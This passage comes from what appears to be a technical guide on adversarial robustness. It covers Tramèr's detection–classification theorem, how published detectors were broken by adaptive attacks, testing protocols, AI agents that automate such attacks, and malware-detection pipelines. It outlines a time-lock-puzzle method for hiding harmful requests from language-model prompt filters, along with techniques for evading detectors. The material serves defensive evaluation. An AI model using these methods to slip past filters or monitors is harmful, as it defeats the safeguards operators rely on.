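Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on an unaltered input x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε of x. Robust accuracy with detection is the share of unaltered inputs on which the system is robust. Because the system must label x itself correctly, one that rejects everything has a robust accuracy of zero.

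The new classifier uses this system as a component. Given an input z, which an attacker may have altered, it works as follows:

1. Run the system on z. If the system accepts z, return its label.
2. If the system rejects z, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Suppose the system is robust on x, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach z. If the system accepts z, the label is correct, because z is within ε of x. If the system rejects z, the search will find an accepted input within ε/2 of z, because x is one. The search may find a different input x′ first. Since x and x′ are each within ε/2 of z, the triangle inequality puts x′ within ε of x. The system accepted x′, so its label must be correct.

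An image with a single pixel shows why the distance halves. Let the original brightness be 100 and ε be 8, and suppose the system labels 100 and 103 correctly and rejects everything else from 92 to 108. An attacker changes the pixel to 104, which the system rejects. The classifier searches within 4 of that value, from 100 to 108, finds 100 or 103, and returns the right label. If the attacker had changed the pixel to 107, the search would have run from 103 to 111 and might have stopped at 110, which is more than 8 from the original, so the system may label it wrongly.

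Error-correcting codes work the same way. A sender can protect one bit by sending it five times, as 00000 or 11111. If noise flips between one and four of the bits, the receiver sees a mixture and detects the error. The receiver can correct the error by choosing the closer valid string, but only if noise flipped at most two bits.

The search in step 2 makes the classifier too slow to use. At a distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine values, so the number of candidate images has more than 2,900 digits. A gradient search would be quicker, but it could miss the accepted inputs, and the classifier's output would then be a guess.

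The theorem also turns some known limits on classifiers into limits on detectors. In the artificial task by Tsipras and colleagues described earlier, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy against shifts of 0.06. So a system with a detector and 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy on this task against shifts of 0.12. Tramèr's text halves the distance instead of doubling it, which does not follow from the theorem. Limits that concern only computing time do not carry over, because the constructed classifier is so slow.

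### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector searches all inputs within ε/2 of an input z and rejects z if the classifier labels any of them differently from z.

Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε to reach z, and the detector accepts z. The point halfway between x and z is within ε/2 of both. The classifier must give this point the same label as z, or the detector would have rejected z. That label must be correct, because the classifier is robust at ε/2 around x, so z is also labeled correctly. Tramèr states this result for any measure of distance, but the proof requires a halfway point, which does not always exist. For instance, if an attacker may change a single byte of a file, no file is half a byte from both the original and the altered version.

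The two constructions affect accuracy on clean inputs differently. The classifier built from a detector is at least as accurate on them as the original system. The detector built from a classifier rejects every clean input within ε/2 of a decision boundary, so its clean accuracy drops to the classifier's robust accuracy. Starting from the classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4/255, the second construction gives 79% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, but its clean accuracy is also only 79%, which means it rejects or mislabels 21% of clean images.

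This detector is also too slow to run exactly. A usable approximation, like the certified detector described earlier, rejects every input that it fails to prove robust. It sometimes fails to prove this for inputs that are robust, so it rejects even more unmanipulated inputs.

### Checking whether a claim is plausible

Tramèr uses the theorem to compare claims about detectors with the better-tested record of robust classifiers. Most papers on detectors do not report robust accuracy with detection, but a reader can bound it from three more common figures:

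robust error with detection ≤ false positive rate + false negative rate + ordinary error

The false negative rate is the share of attacks that the detector misses, and the ordinary error is the classifier's error rate on unmodified inputs. The sum may count some inputs twice, so the paper's claim may be stronger than the bound. The reader then halves the attack distance and looks up the best robust classifier at that distance. If the detector's figure is higher than that classifier's accuracy, its designers have either made a breakthrough in robust classification or overestimated their detector.

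In 2019, Miller and colleagues published a CIFAR-10 detector whose claimed robust accuracy with detection was 75% at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9. If that claim is correct, the theorem implies that a slow classifier exists with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, whereas the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 30%.

Another example is a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, who tested it against attacks designed to evade it. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 distance of 4, the ordinary error was 5%, the false negative rate at most 19% and the false positive rate at most 20%. These add up to 44%, so the claimed robust accuracy with detection was at least 56%. The best classifier at a distance of 2 reached a robust accuracy of 10%. The team's results on handwritten digits were even less believable, because they allowed a distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and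 the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore often swap one for the other.

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than the best of the time. They include five designs from the earlier section on detectors that check each input:

| Detector | Dataset | Distance ε | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at ε/2 |
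|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra category (Grosse and colleagues) | Handwritten digits | ℓ∞ 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (Ma and colleagues) | Handwritten digits | ℓ2 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Density (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance (Lee and colleagues, 2018) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing (Xu and colleagues) | ImageNet | ℓ2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

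Most of the 14 teams had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade them. Tramèr reads such results as claims about the worst case, which some of the teams might dispute. Tramèr chose the 14 partly because their figures were easy to convert, so 12 out of 14 is not an estimate for the whole field.

The gaps of four and seven points in the first and third rows are weak evidence, because classifiers have improved since then. The Mahalanobis result still stands out because it implies 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, while the best CIFAR-10 classifiers described earlier reach about 75% at the smaller distance of 8/255.

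A buyer can run the same check on a vendor's figures. Suppose a vendor reports that a detector is 97% accurate on a test set in which half the inputs are altered. The false positive and false negative rates add up to 6%, twice the 3% error. If the classifier's ordinary error is 5%, the claimed robust accuracy with detection is at least 89%. If the figures are for CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the buyer should compare that 89% with the 75% that the best classifiers reach at 8/255, and be sceptical. The calculation can't be done from an AUC score alone. The check can only expose claims that are too good, so a detector that passes may still be weak.

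Certified defences allow a cleaner comparison because their robust accuracy is proven, so no attack can lower it. The best certified classifier that Tramèr cites has 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. By the converse theorem, it can be turned into a slow detector with 39% robust accuracy at 8/255. A fast certified detector that other researchers built separately reached 37% at that distance. At twice these distances, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%. These similar results support the factor of two, although Tramèr considers the comparison less meaningful for certified defences. A slow certified classifier would be no surprise, because anyone with unlimited time could certify an ordinary robust classifier by checking every point within the budget.

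### What the theorem leaves open

The "nearly" in Tramèr's title allows for detection to have a real advantage over classification. At 8/255, the best classifiers of the time had about 67% robust accuracy, while the construction above reaches 79% with detection. Rejecting inputs could therefore prevent about a third of the failures, if a fast method existed and the lower clean accuracy were acceptable.

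The plausibility check also assumes that slow robust classifiers are about as hard to build as fast ones, which nobody has proved. If extra computing time made robustness easy, a detector that implied an excellent slow classifier would be unremarkable. Tramèr argues that the main limit is data rather than computing time, since adversarially trained networks can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images. The constructed classifier also uses its extra computing time only when classifying inputs, after training has finished. The gains from synthetic images described earlier fit this argument, although longer training and larger networks have also helped.

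The theorem does not cover some attacks because the usual measure of their size is not a proper distance. An adversarial patch is a sticker-like region in which the attacker can change every pixel, and researchers usually measure it by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. An attacker can place a small patch in one corner of an image and another in the opposite corner in two small steps, but no single patch of twice the size covers both. This measure therefore violates the triangle inequality, which the proof requires.

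A similar problem arises for malware when a detector is robust only to added content. To get back to the original file, the constructed classifier would have to search by removing content. It might remove part of the malicious code and reach a file that the system correctly accepts as harmless. The theorem also assumes that the system classifies each input independently, so it does not cover detectors that compare queries over time.

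Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, studied another way around the limit, in which the defender trains on a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before answering. They combined this with Tramèr's converse construction, rejecting any input within ε/3 of a decision boundary. In theory, the combination tolerates changes three times as large as training on the batch alone does, for data with the same separation between classes. This guarantee applies only if the procedure finds a suitable model, which it may fail to do.

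A practical version reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier. The comparison favours the new method because it counts rejected attacks as successes. By Tramèr's measure, the result is plausible but not a breakthrough, since the classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 already implied a slow detector with 79% at 8/255. Palumbo and colleagues added a method that people can run, though it requires new training for each batch.

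Robust accuracy with detection also does not penalize a system for rejecting altered inputs. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that a system can then score well while rejecting many slightly changed inputs that it could have labelled correctly. They penalize rejecting an input with a small change more than rejecting one with a large change. Their objection matters little for a file that is malicious anyway, but a photo service has to handle legitimate pictures with slight noise or compression.

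### Detecting an attack or repairing the answer

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) studies a related question without limiting how far the attacker can change an input. Instead, it limits each side's computing time and number of training samples. The defender trains a model and shows it to the attacker, who then submits a batch of inputs. With detection, the defender can only flag the batch or accept the model's answers. With mitigation, the defender can also replace those answers with better ones. Neither defence may flag more than a small share of honest batches.

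Gluch and Goldwasser proved in April 2025 that, for classification, a defence by detection exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does. Turning detection into mitigation is trivial, because the defender can return the model's answers unchanged along with the flag. To turn mitigation into detection, the defender computes the improved answers, compares them with the model's and flags the batch if too many differ. This works because both sets of answers are mostly right on honest inputs, and so mostly agree, whereas a successful attack makes the model wrong where the improved answers are right.

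The conversion loses some quality. If the mitigation has an error limit of 1% and a failure probability of 1%, the proof guarantees a detector that flags up to 8% of honest batches and can pass batches in which 7% of the model's answers are wrong. The conversion is fast, unlike Tramèr's constructions, but its result about classifiers is weaker. A defence by mitigation may still flag inputs, so the result does not turn a detector into a classifier that must answer every input.

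Comparing outputs does not work for models that generate text or other content, because two good translations of a sentence usually differ, so a disagreement does not prove that the input is adversarial. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed an artificial task in which mitigation is possible and detection is not. Each input has a difficulty level, and a valid answer to an input at level k is an input at level k + √k or higher. A model trained on K samples can handle levels up to about K. An attacker starts at level 1 and feeds the model its own answers until it fails, then submits the last input in encrypted form. Half of the honest inputs are encrypted too, so a detector cannot tell that this one is unusually hard.

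The defender can still answer it by collecting on the order of √K fresh samples (100 when K = 10,000) and improving the model slightly. The attacker cannot reach much harder levels, because that would take more samples than the attacker and the model have combined. The proof assumes that several advanced cryptographic tools are secure, including encryption that allows computation on data without decrypting it.

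A later version of the paper replaces these definitions and distinguishes a defender who fixes the model and the flagging rule before the attack from an *active* defender, who can work out new answers after seeing the input. It proves that any active defence for classification can be converted into a fixed one about as large as the active defender's training and answering procedures combined. For generation, it gives two tasks on which active defences succeed and fixed ones fail. The active defender needs extra computing time in one task and fresh samples in the other.

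The new version also proves that every learnable task with two labels has either a defence or a transferable attack. A transferable attack fools all defenders below a certain size without looking unusual to them. The winning side may need roughly the square of the other side's computing power. Some generative tasks have neither a fixed defence nor a transferable attack.

The dichotomy is less useful in practice than it sounds. With the paper's settings and a classifier that errs on 1% of honest inputs, a defence counts as successful if an attacker can cause errors on no more than about 25% of inputs, or if the attack changes the flag rate by as little as 0.005 percentage points. The definition sets no limit on how many honest inputs the defender flags. It is still unknown whether classification needs the quadratic gap in computing power.

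### Language models that no fast filter can protect

A prompt filter is a detector that reads each user's request to a language model and blocks those that would lead to harmful output. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some language models have no efficient prompt filter. An attacker can easily write harmful prompts for these models that no filter can distinguish from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model.

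The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a fixed amount of work to solve. A standard version asks for the result of squaring a number many times, keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. For example, if n = 7 × 11 = 77 and the starting number is 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut by dividing the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and keeping the remainder, 4. The answer is then 2⁴ = 16. With large primes, cryptographers believe that anyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help.

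The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. A small language model writes a harmless-looking prompt, and the attacker uses these bits in place of the random choices it would normally make.
3. The target model works backwards from the prompt to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

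A filter can also recover the bits, but without time to solve the puzzle it cannot distinguish them from ordinary randomness. Ball and colleagues justify limiting the filter's speed by arguing that an operator who had a trusted filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the model has a public key, the researchers can also rule out filters that run longer than the model, as long as the filter's running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. Another theorem covers filters that check the model's output.

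Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, since it has to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. They reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through an Ethereum contract flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical. The theorem shows only that no filtering method works for every possible model, which leaves open whether filters can work for a particular model that people use.

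The theorem about filters has even less bearing on malware, spam and image classifiers. Its proof needs a model that does far more computation than its filter and can follow instructions hidden in its input. An ordinary classifier only picks a label, and its owner can run a detector that uses as much computation as the classifier or several times more. The owner can also give the detector access to the classifier's internal activations, whereas the filters in the theorem have no access to the model's internals. The attacker in the theorem can write any prompt, while someone evading a malware detector has to start with a harmful program and keep it working. Tramèr's theorem is the more relevant limit for these classifiers when a distance describes what the attacker can change.

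## Testing a defence before relying on it

Tramèr's theorem can expose an implausibly strong claim about a defence, but it cannot show that the defence works. Testing that requires attacking the defence, and an attack may fail only because it was weak. This has happened so often that *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them.

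The test protocol below is based mostly on a checklist that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They warn against following it mechanically, because some useless defences would probably pass every item.

### Fix the attacker and the budget

Before running any attack, the tester writes down the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes, so that nobody can tighten the limits on those changes after seeing the results. An attack that exceeds the limits may still reveal a serious weakness in the product, but it does not refute the claim that the defence works within them.

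The threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, under which the method is public and only a small key stays secret. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by sending queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A model's weights are also a poor secret, since replacing them requires retraining the model.

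### Measure the effect on honest inputs

The tester next measures clean accuracy for the same model with and without the defence. For a detector, the tester chooses the threshold using one set of unmanipulated inputs, measures the false positive rate on another, and keeps that threshold for every attack. Otherwise, the tester could combine the detection rate from a loose threshold with the false positive rate from a strict one. The unmanipulated inputs should include noisy ones, such as blurred photographs, if the service has to accept them.

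Low false positive rates take a lot of data to confirm. If a detector raises no false alarms on n honest inputs, the true rate is probably below 3/n. Supporting a claim of 0.01% therefore takes at least 30,000 honest inputs with no false alarms, and the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images.

### Run the standard attacks

Standard attacks are easy to run and catch the worst failures. The tests should include different kinds of attack: a gradient search with many steps, an attack that uses only the classifier's scores, one that uses only its labels, and a transfer attack. Three variants of projected gradient descent (PGD) test little more than one does. A defence trained on PGD also needs testing with other attacks, because it may have adapted to that particular search.

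Each attack has to run until it stops improving. For photographs with a perturbation budget of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues found that gradient attacks generally stop improving within 100 to 1,000 steps, while attacks without gradients may need more than 100,000 queries. A simple check is to double the number of steps and see whether more attacks succeed.

The tester should count an input as robust only if no attack on it fools the classifier. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 50 of 100 images. Robust accuracy is 50% if they fool it on the same 50 images, but zero if the two sets don't overlap. A table listing the attacks separately would show 50% for each attack in both cases.

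Testers should also run every attack against the undefended model, where it should succeed almost every time. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty, and its failure against the defence is not evidence that the defence works.

### Design an attack for the whole system

A fixed attack is designed for a goal chosen before the defence existed, usually to make a classifier give the wrong label. An adaptive attack is designed to meet every condition the attacker needs to succeed. If the defence includes a detector, the input must both get the wrong label and avoid detection.

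If a detector misses 1% of the permitted alterations that fool the classifier, it will catch 99% of the attempts by an attack that ignores the detector and finds one of these alterations at random. An attacker who searches for the alterations it misses may succeed every time. The 99% detection rate therefore applies only to the first kind of attack, and an attacker can switch to the second.

The Odds are Odd, a 2019 detector, adds noise to an input and flags the input if the classifier's scores shift in an unusual way. PGD tends to produce images that the classifier mislabels with abnormally high confidence. Attacks that minimise the change to an image leave it so close to the decision boundary that noise flips the label. Both kinds stand out, and the detector's designers reported catching 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr,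 Carlini and colleagues instead searched for altered images whose scores resembled those of ordinary images from another category and stayed stable under noise. The detector caught none of them, though it does flag some unaltered images.

Stopping an attack that beat an earlier defence does not show that a new defence is robust. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. They recommend treating old attacks as a sanity check and putting most of the effort into attacking the weakest parts of the new defence.

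### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors from seven papers. They first used a strong attack that targeted the classifier but was not designed to evade the detector. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, mainly because the original tests had used weaker attacks. They then designed attacks for each detector. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

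The table shows three of the detectors. The first two appeared in the earlier section on detectors that check each input. The third, by Feinman and colleagues, runs the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flags inputs whose predictions vary. The last column compares the average ℓ2 change that an informed attacker needs with the change needed when there is no detector:

| Detector | Dataset | Weak attacks caught | Strong attack caught, attacker unaware of detector | Change needed by informed attacker |
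|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network reading activations (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 99% | 81%, with 28% false positives | 1.3 times |
| Extra category (Grosse and colleagues) | Handwritten digits | nearly 100% | 98.5% | 1.1 times |
| Randomised classifier (Feinman and colleagues) | Handwritten digits | 96% | 75% | 1.8 times |
| Randomised classifier (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | – | 95% | about 5 times |

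The extra-category detector caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of it, but an attacker who knew about it evaded it every time by making changes only 10% larger. Keeping the trained model secret barely helped, because an attacker who trained a copy on different data still fooled the real system 98% of the time, the same rate as without the defence.

Carlini and Wagner considered all of the ten detectors completely broken except the randomised classifier, although the larger changes needed to fool it were still invisible on CIFAR-10. It still caught 60% of the altered images in their first adaptive attack, because the search was working with quantities of very different sizes and made little progress. After they reformulated the search's goal, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. A team that stopped after the first attempt could have sincerely reported that its detector withstood an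 adaptive attack.

Two other mistakes were testing on unrepresentative data and comparing a defence with a weak baseline. One detector worked on handwritten digits because the attacks changed pixels at the edge of the images, which are almost always black in normal ones. It could not distinguish attacked images from normal ones on CIFAR-10, where images have no such border. Another defence, which discarded most of the detail in each image, made a simple network almost three times as hard to attack, but the defended network was still less robust than almost any undefended convolutional network, the usual type for images.

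### Thirteen defences in 2020

By 2020, nearly every paper on a new defence included an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences, each based on a different idea, and substantially reduced the robustness of all of them. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the findings. Some of the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Defence | Robust accuracy reported | After re-testing | Main error in the original test |
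|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Relied on gradients that the design makes useless |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Unstable arithmetic spoiled the gradients |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Stopped the search too early |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Did not average out the defence's randomness at each step |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Did not average out the defence's randomness at each step |
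| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | Gave the attack the wrong goal |

(The budget was about 8/255 except for ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01, or about 2.5/255. The last row allows 5% false positives.)

Breaking the ensemble diversity defence took hardly any new ideas. The original test used an attack with ten small steps. Larger steps alone cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Adding more steps then cut it to 10%, and repeating the search from other starting points cut it to 7%. A different kind of attack, repeated a few times, cut it to zero.

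Asymmetrical adversarial training is a more worrying case, because its designers had done almost everything right and Tramèr and colleagues expected it to withstand attack. It trains one detector per category and picks the category whose detector gives the highest score. The original attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong categories. Even a perfect search for that goal could fail to fool the system, because it could raise every detector's score equally and leave the label unchanged. In other tests too, the attack maximises a number that can rise without bringing the attacker any closer to fooling the system.

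Three of the defences in the table need comparing with simpler alternatives. A network with mixup inference scored 1.4 points higher than the same network without it. Combining adversarial training with either k-Winners Take All or ME-Net produced a less robust network than adversarial training alone. This is probably because the added component also weakened the attack used during training, so the network never trained on strong adversarial examples.

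The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. One 2019 detector's designers had tested it with an attack whose goal combined four terms that a search could hardly satisfy together, and their code left out a standard step of PGD. A simpler attack reduced accuracy to 0% without ever setting off the detector. Designers of complicated defences are tempted to test them with complicated attacks, and it is much harder to tell why those fail.

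### Check for warning signs

Some test results contradict each other or common sense. They usually mean that the attack was faulty and that the reported robustness is too high:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | Recomputing the gradient should help the search |
| A larger budget lowers the success rate | Every change that the smaller budget permits is still permitted |
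| Success stays below 100% however large the budget | The attacker could replace the input with one from another category |
| An attack without gradients, or a transfer attack, beats one with full knowledge | An attacker with full knowledge could run the weaker attack too |
| Random changes find errors that the search missed | The search should beat guessing |
| An adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence | The attacker's extra knowledge should be useful |

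The third sign revealed the problem with the error-correcting codes. Their reported accuracy was nearly 40% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image the same grey, so a ten-category classifier can only guess, and accuracy should have fallen to about 10%. The designers had presented the curve of accuracy against budget as evidence that the robustness was real, because accuracy fell as the budget grew. Similarly, some attacks on a detector for altered speech recordings failed even with no limit on how much they could change the sound.

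For software, the third sign applies only if the permitted changes can eventually turn any malicious file into one that the system accepts. It does not apply to a monotone classifier when the attacker can only add content.

Gradient masking causes several of these signs, but so can ordinary programming errors. The absence of warning signs is weak evidence of robustness, as is a model that looks sensible on inspection. One 2024 defence had gradients that resembled recognisable objects, and its designers offered this as partial evidence of robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) tested the defence directly and found very little robustness.

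### Publish the code and the model

Even careful testers can miss their own mistakes, so the last step is to let other people attack the defence. They need the code, the trained model that produced the reported results, and a simple way to run one input through the complete defence. Carlini and colleagues mention that researchers re-testing defences from a 2018 conference spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Code was unavailable for seven of the ten detectors in Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study, but all thirteen teams in the 2020 study supplied theirs.

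A security vendor may have good reasons not to publish its product, but it can still give an independent tester the access that publication would allow, under a confidentiality agreement. This serves one buyer well, but it doesn't produce the years of public attempts to break a defence that make adversarial training comparatively trustworthy.

### Automated testing by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could test every defence thoroughly. AutoAttack, one such tool, had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied. On two of those four it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to many detectors. AI agents that read a defence's code and write an attack for it might overcome some of the limits of automated testing.

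Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI agents break defences in *AutoAdvExBench*. Their strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of defences written as teaching exercises but only 37% of defences in real research code. Claude Opus 4, the best single model they mention, broke 79% and 30% respectively. In an earlier version by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (March 2025), the benchmark has 24 exercises and 51 research implementations of image defences. An agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and it breaks a defence if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images falls below half its accuracy on unaltered ones.

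Much of the gap came from messy code. None of the agents in the earlier version broke any of the 16 defences that used an outdated programming library, because they kept calling functions that the library did not contain. Even a perfect attacker would not score 100%, because the benchmark includes some adversarially trained models that are robust. The model by Mądry and colleagues would narrowly avoid being counted as broken, because its robust accuracy is slightly more than half its clean accuracy.

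The 37% dates from mid-2025 and probably understates what agents can do now, since the best agent in the March version broke only 21% of the research defences. In 2026, *Claudini* reported that AI agents had devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and it proposed such automated research as the minimum standard for testing a defence. Defences against instructions hidden in the text that AI agents read also need adaptive tests. *AutoDojo* (2026) examined five such defences that held a fixed set of attacks to a low success rate, and an adaptive attack succeeded against four of them.

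Cost is the main change for defenders. In the March version, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a team can run one before every release instead of hiring a specialist once. A successful attack is immediately useful because the team can check that the altered inputs fool the system. The team learns much less from a failed attack, because the agents failed to break many research defences, including some that people had already broken.

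Attackers with a copy of the product can use the same tools at the same price. Many weak defences have been protected by the skill needed to design an adaptive attack, and that protection is disappearing. Vendors whose classifiers run on customers' machines are likely to face these attacks first. Attacks using real malware are still harder to automate than those in this benchmark, where the agents changed pixels and did not have to keep a program working.

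Conventional testing tools are also becoming broader. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) combines more than 50 attacks with a quick check for masked gradients. It reports that the check was correct for about 92% of the configurations it flagged, but this figure does not measure how many masked models the check missed. Tests with several kinds of perturbation budget also found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness, so a model tested against only one kind of change may be much weaker against another.

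### Why a single AUC score misleads

Papers on detectors often report only the AUC, which averages performance over every possible threshold. A working system uses one threshold, usually set to give very few false positives. Two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of attacks at that low false-positive rate.

Suppose detector A scores 80% of attacks higher than any honest input and scores the other 20% no differently from honest inputs. Detector B scores 80% of honest inputs lower than any attack and scores the other 20% no differently from attacks. Both have an AUC of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. At a false positive rate of 1%, detector A catches about 80% of attacks. Detector B catches only 5%, because a threshold that flags 1% of all honest inputs flags 5% of the honest inputs that score like attacks, and therefore 5% of attacks.

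Accuracy alone doesn't show how many attacks a detector misses and how many legitimate inputs it wrongly flags. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably the whole curve of detection rates against false positive rates. For a busy service, even a 1% false positive rate is too high for the main reported result.

### How many alarms are real

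If p is the share of inputs that are attacks, T the detection rate and F the false positive rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

If a service receives a million inputs a day and 100 of them are attacks, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate will catch 95 attacks and wrongly flag 9,999 legitimate inputs. Fewer than 1% of its 10,094 alarms will be real attacks. At one minute per alarm, checking them all would take about 168 hours a day, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

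If the false positive rate were 0.01%, there would be about 195 alarms, of which about 100 would be false. One person could check them all in just over three hours.

A stricter threshold alone rarely reduces false alarms enough without also making the detector miss more attacks. If detection fell to 50%, the service would get about 150 alarms a day, a third of them real, and would miss 50 attacks. Whether that is better than 10,094 alarms a day depends on what the service does with each alarm.

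### What to do with a flagged input

**Rejecting a suspicious input** is immediate and takes few resources, and it suits cases where an honest sender can easily try again. But a rival or vandal might make other people's honest inputs look suspicious, for instance by causing the detector to associate attacks with a harmless pattern that many customers use. Each rejection also helps an attacker who keeps trying, as described earlier. Delayed or uninformative responses help the attacker less, but they make it harder for honest users to correct a mistake.

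A system can send flagged inputs to human reviewers, who can use context that the classifier lacks and whose decisions provide labels for retraining. However, an attacker can overwhelm them with false alarms. Suppose a team can review 500 inputs a day and normally gets 195 alarms. If an attacker submits 5,000 harmless inputs designed to set off the detector, the total rises to 5,195, and a real attack has less than a 10% chance of being reviewed that day if the team picks inputs at random. The owner has to decide in advance what happens to unreviewed inputs. Releasing them would let an attacker get a real attack through by flooding the queue, while holding them would let an attacker stop the service the same way. Reviewers who see almost nothing but false alarms may also start approving inputs without looking closely.

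**A slower second check**, such as running a file in a sandbox, can remove most false alarms before anyone sees them. If it caught 99% of the real attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the legitimate inputs sent to it, the original 10,094 alarms would shrink to about 194, of which 94 would be real. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. However, a legitimate input that one check wrongly flags may well be flagged by the other, and an adaptive attacker will look for files that pass both. The slower check also uses computing time, which an attacker can waste. At ten seconds per input, the normal alarms take about 28 hours of processor time a day, while a million inputs designed to trigger the check would take 116 days. A noticeable delay can also reveal which inputs the first detector flagged.

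Many services will need a combination, with limits on how much of the slower check or the review queue any one sender can use. The tester should attack these limits too. If flooding the queue lets a malicious file through, the system has failed even though the detector flagged it.

### What a buyer should ask for

- A written description of the attacker and the permitted changes, in terms of the files, messages or images that the buyer actually receives.
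- Clean accuracy with and without the defence, and the false positive rate on a sample of the buyer's own traffic.
- The detection rate at the threshold the product will use, under attacks designed for the whole system by people who did not build it.
- A curve of attack success against budget, with the same attacks run on the undefended model.
- Access for an independent tester to the code and to the exact model on sale.
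- The expected number of alarms a day at the buyer's own attack rate, and what the system does when it can't process them all.
- The date of the last adaptive test, and a commitment to repeat it after every update to the model.

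## Defending a whole pipeline: Gmail and Windows malware detection

Most security products run files through several components in sequence. A fast check comes first, and only files that are still uncertain go on to slower, more thorough checks. The pipeline's robustness depends on how easily an attacker can fool each component and on what each component is allowed to do with a file.

### Why products chain components

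A typical malware detector first checks a file for signatures, which are byte patterns that analysts have found in known malware. In static analysis, a classifier then examines the file without running it. Finally, dynamic analysis judges what the program does when it runs. *SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) timed these stages on harmless Windows programs. Checking 2,700 signatures took 0.065 seconds per file on average, static analysis took 0.22 seconds, and dynamic analysis in an emulator (a simulated computer) took 3 seconds.

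Large services cannot spend seconds on every file. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google classifier that identifies the types of hundreds of billions of files a week in Gmail and Google Drive. It took 5.77 milliseconds per file in the paper's tests. Processing 100 billion files a week at that speed would require about 950 processors running continuously, compared with about half a million at three seconds per file.

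Microsoft says its Defender antivirus runs checks in a similar order. Small models on the user's computer classify a file within milliseconds. If they flag it as suspicious, cloud models examine a description of it, larger networks analyze its full contents within seconds, and a sandbox runs it. Some of the cloud models are monotone, meaning that adding content to a file cannot lower its malice score.

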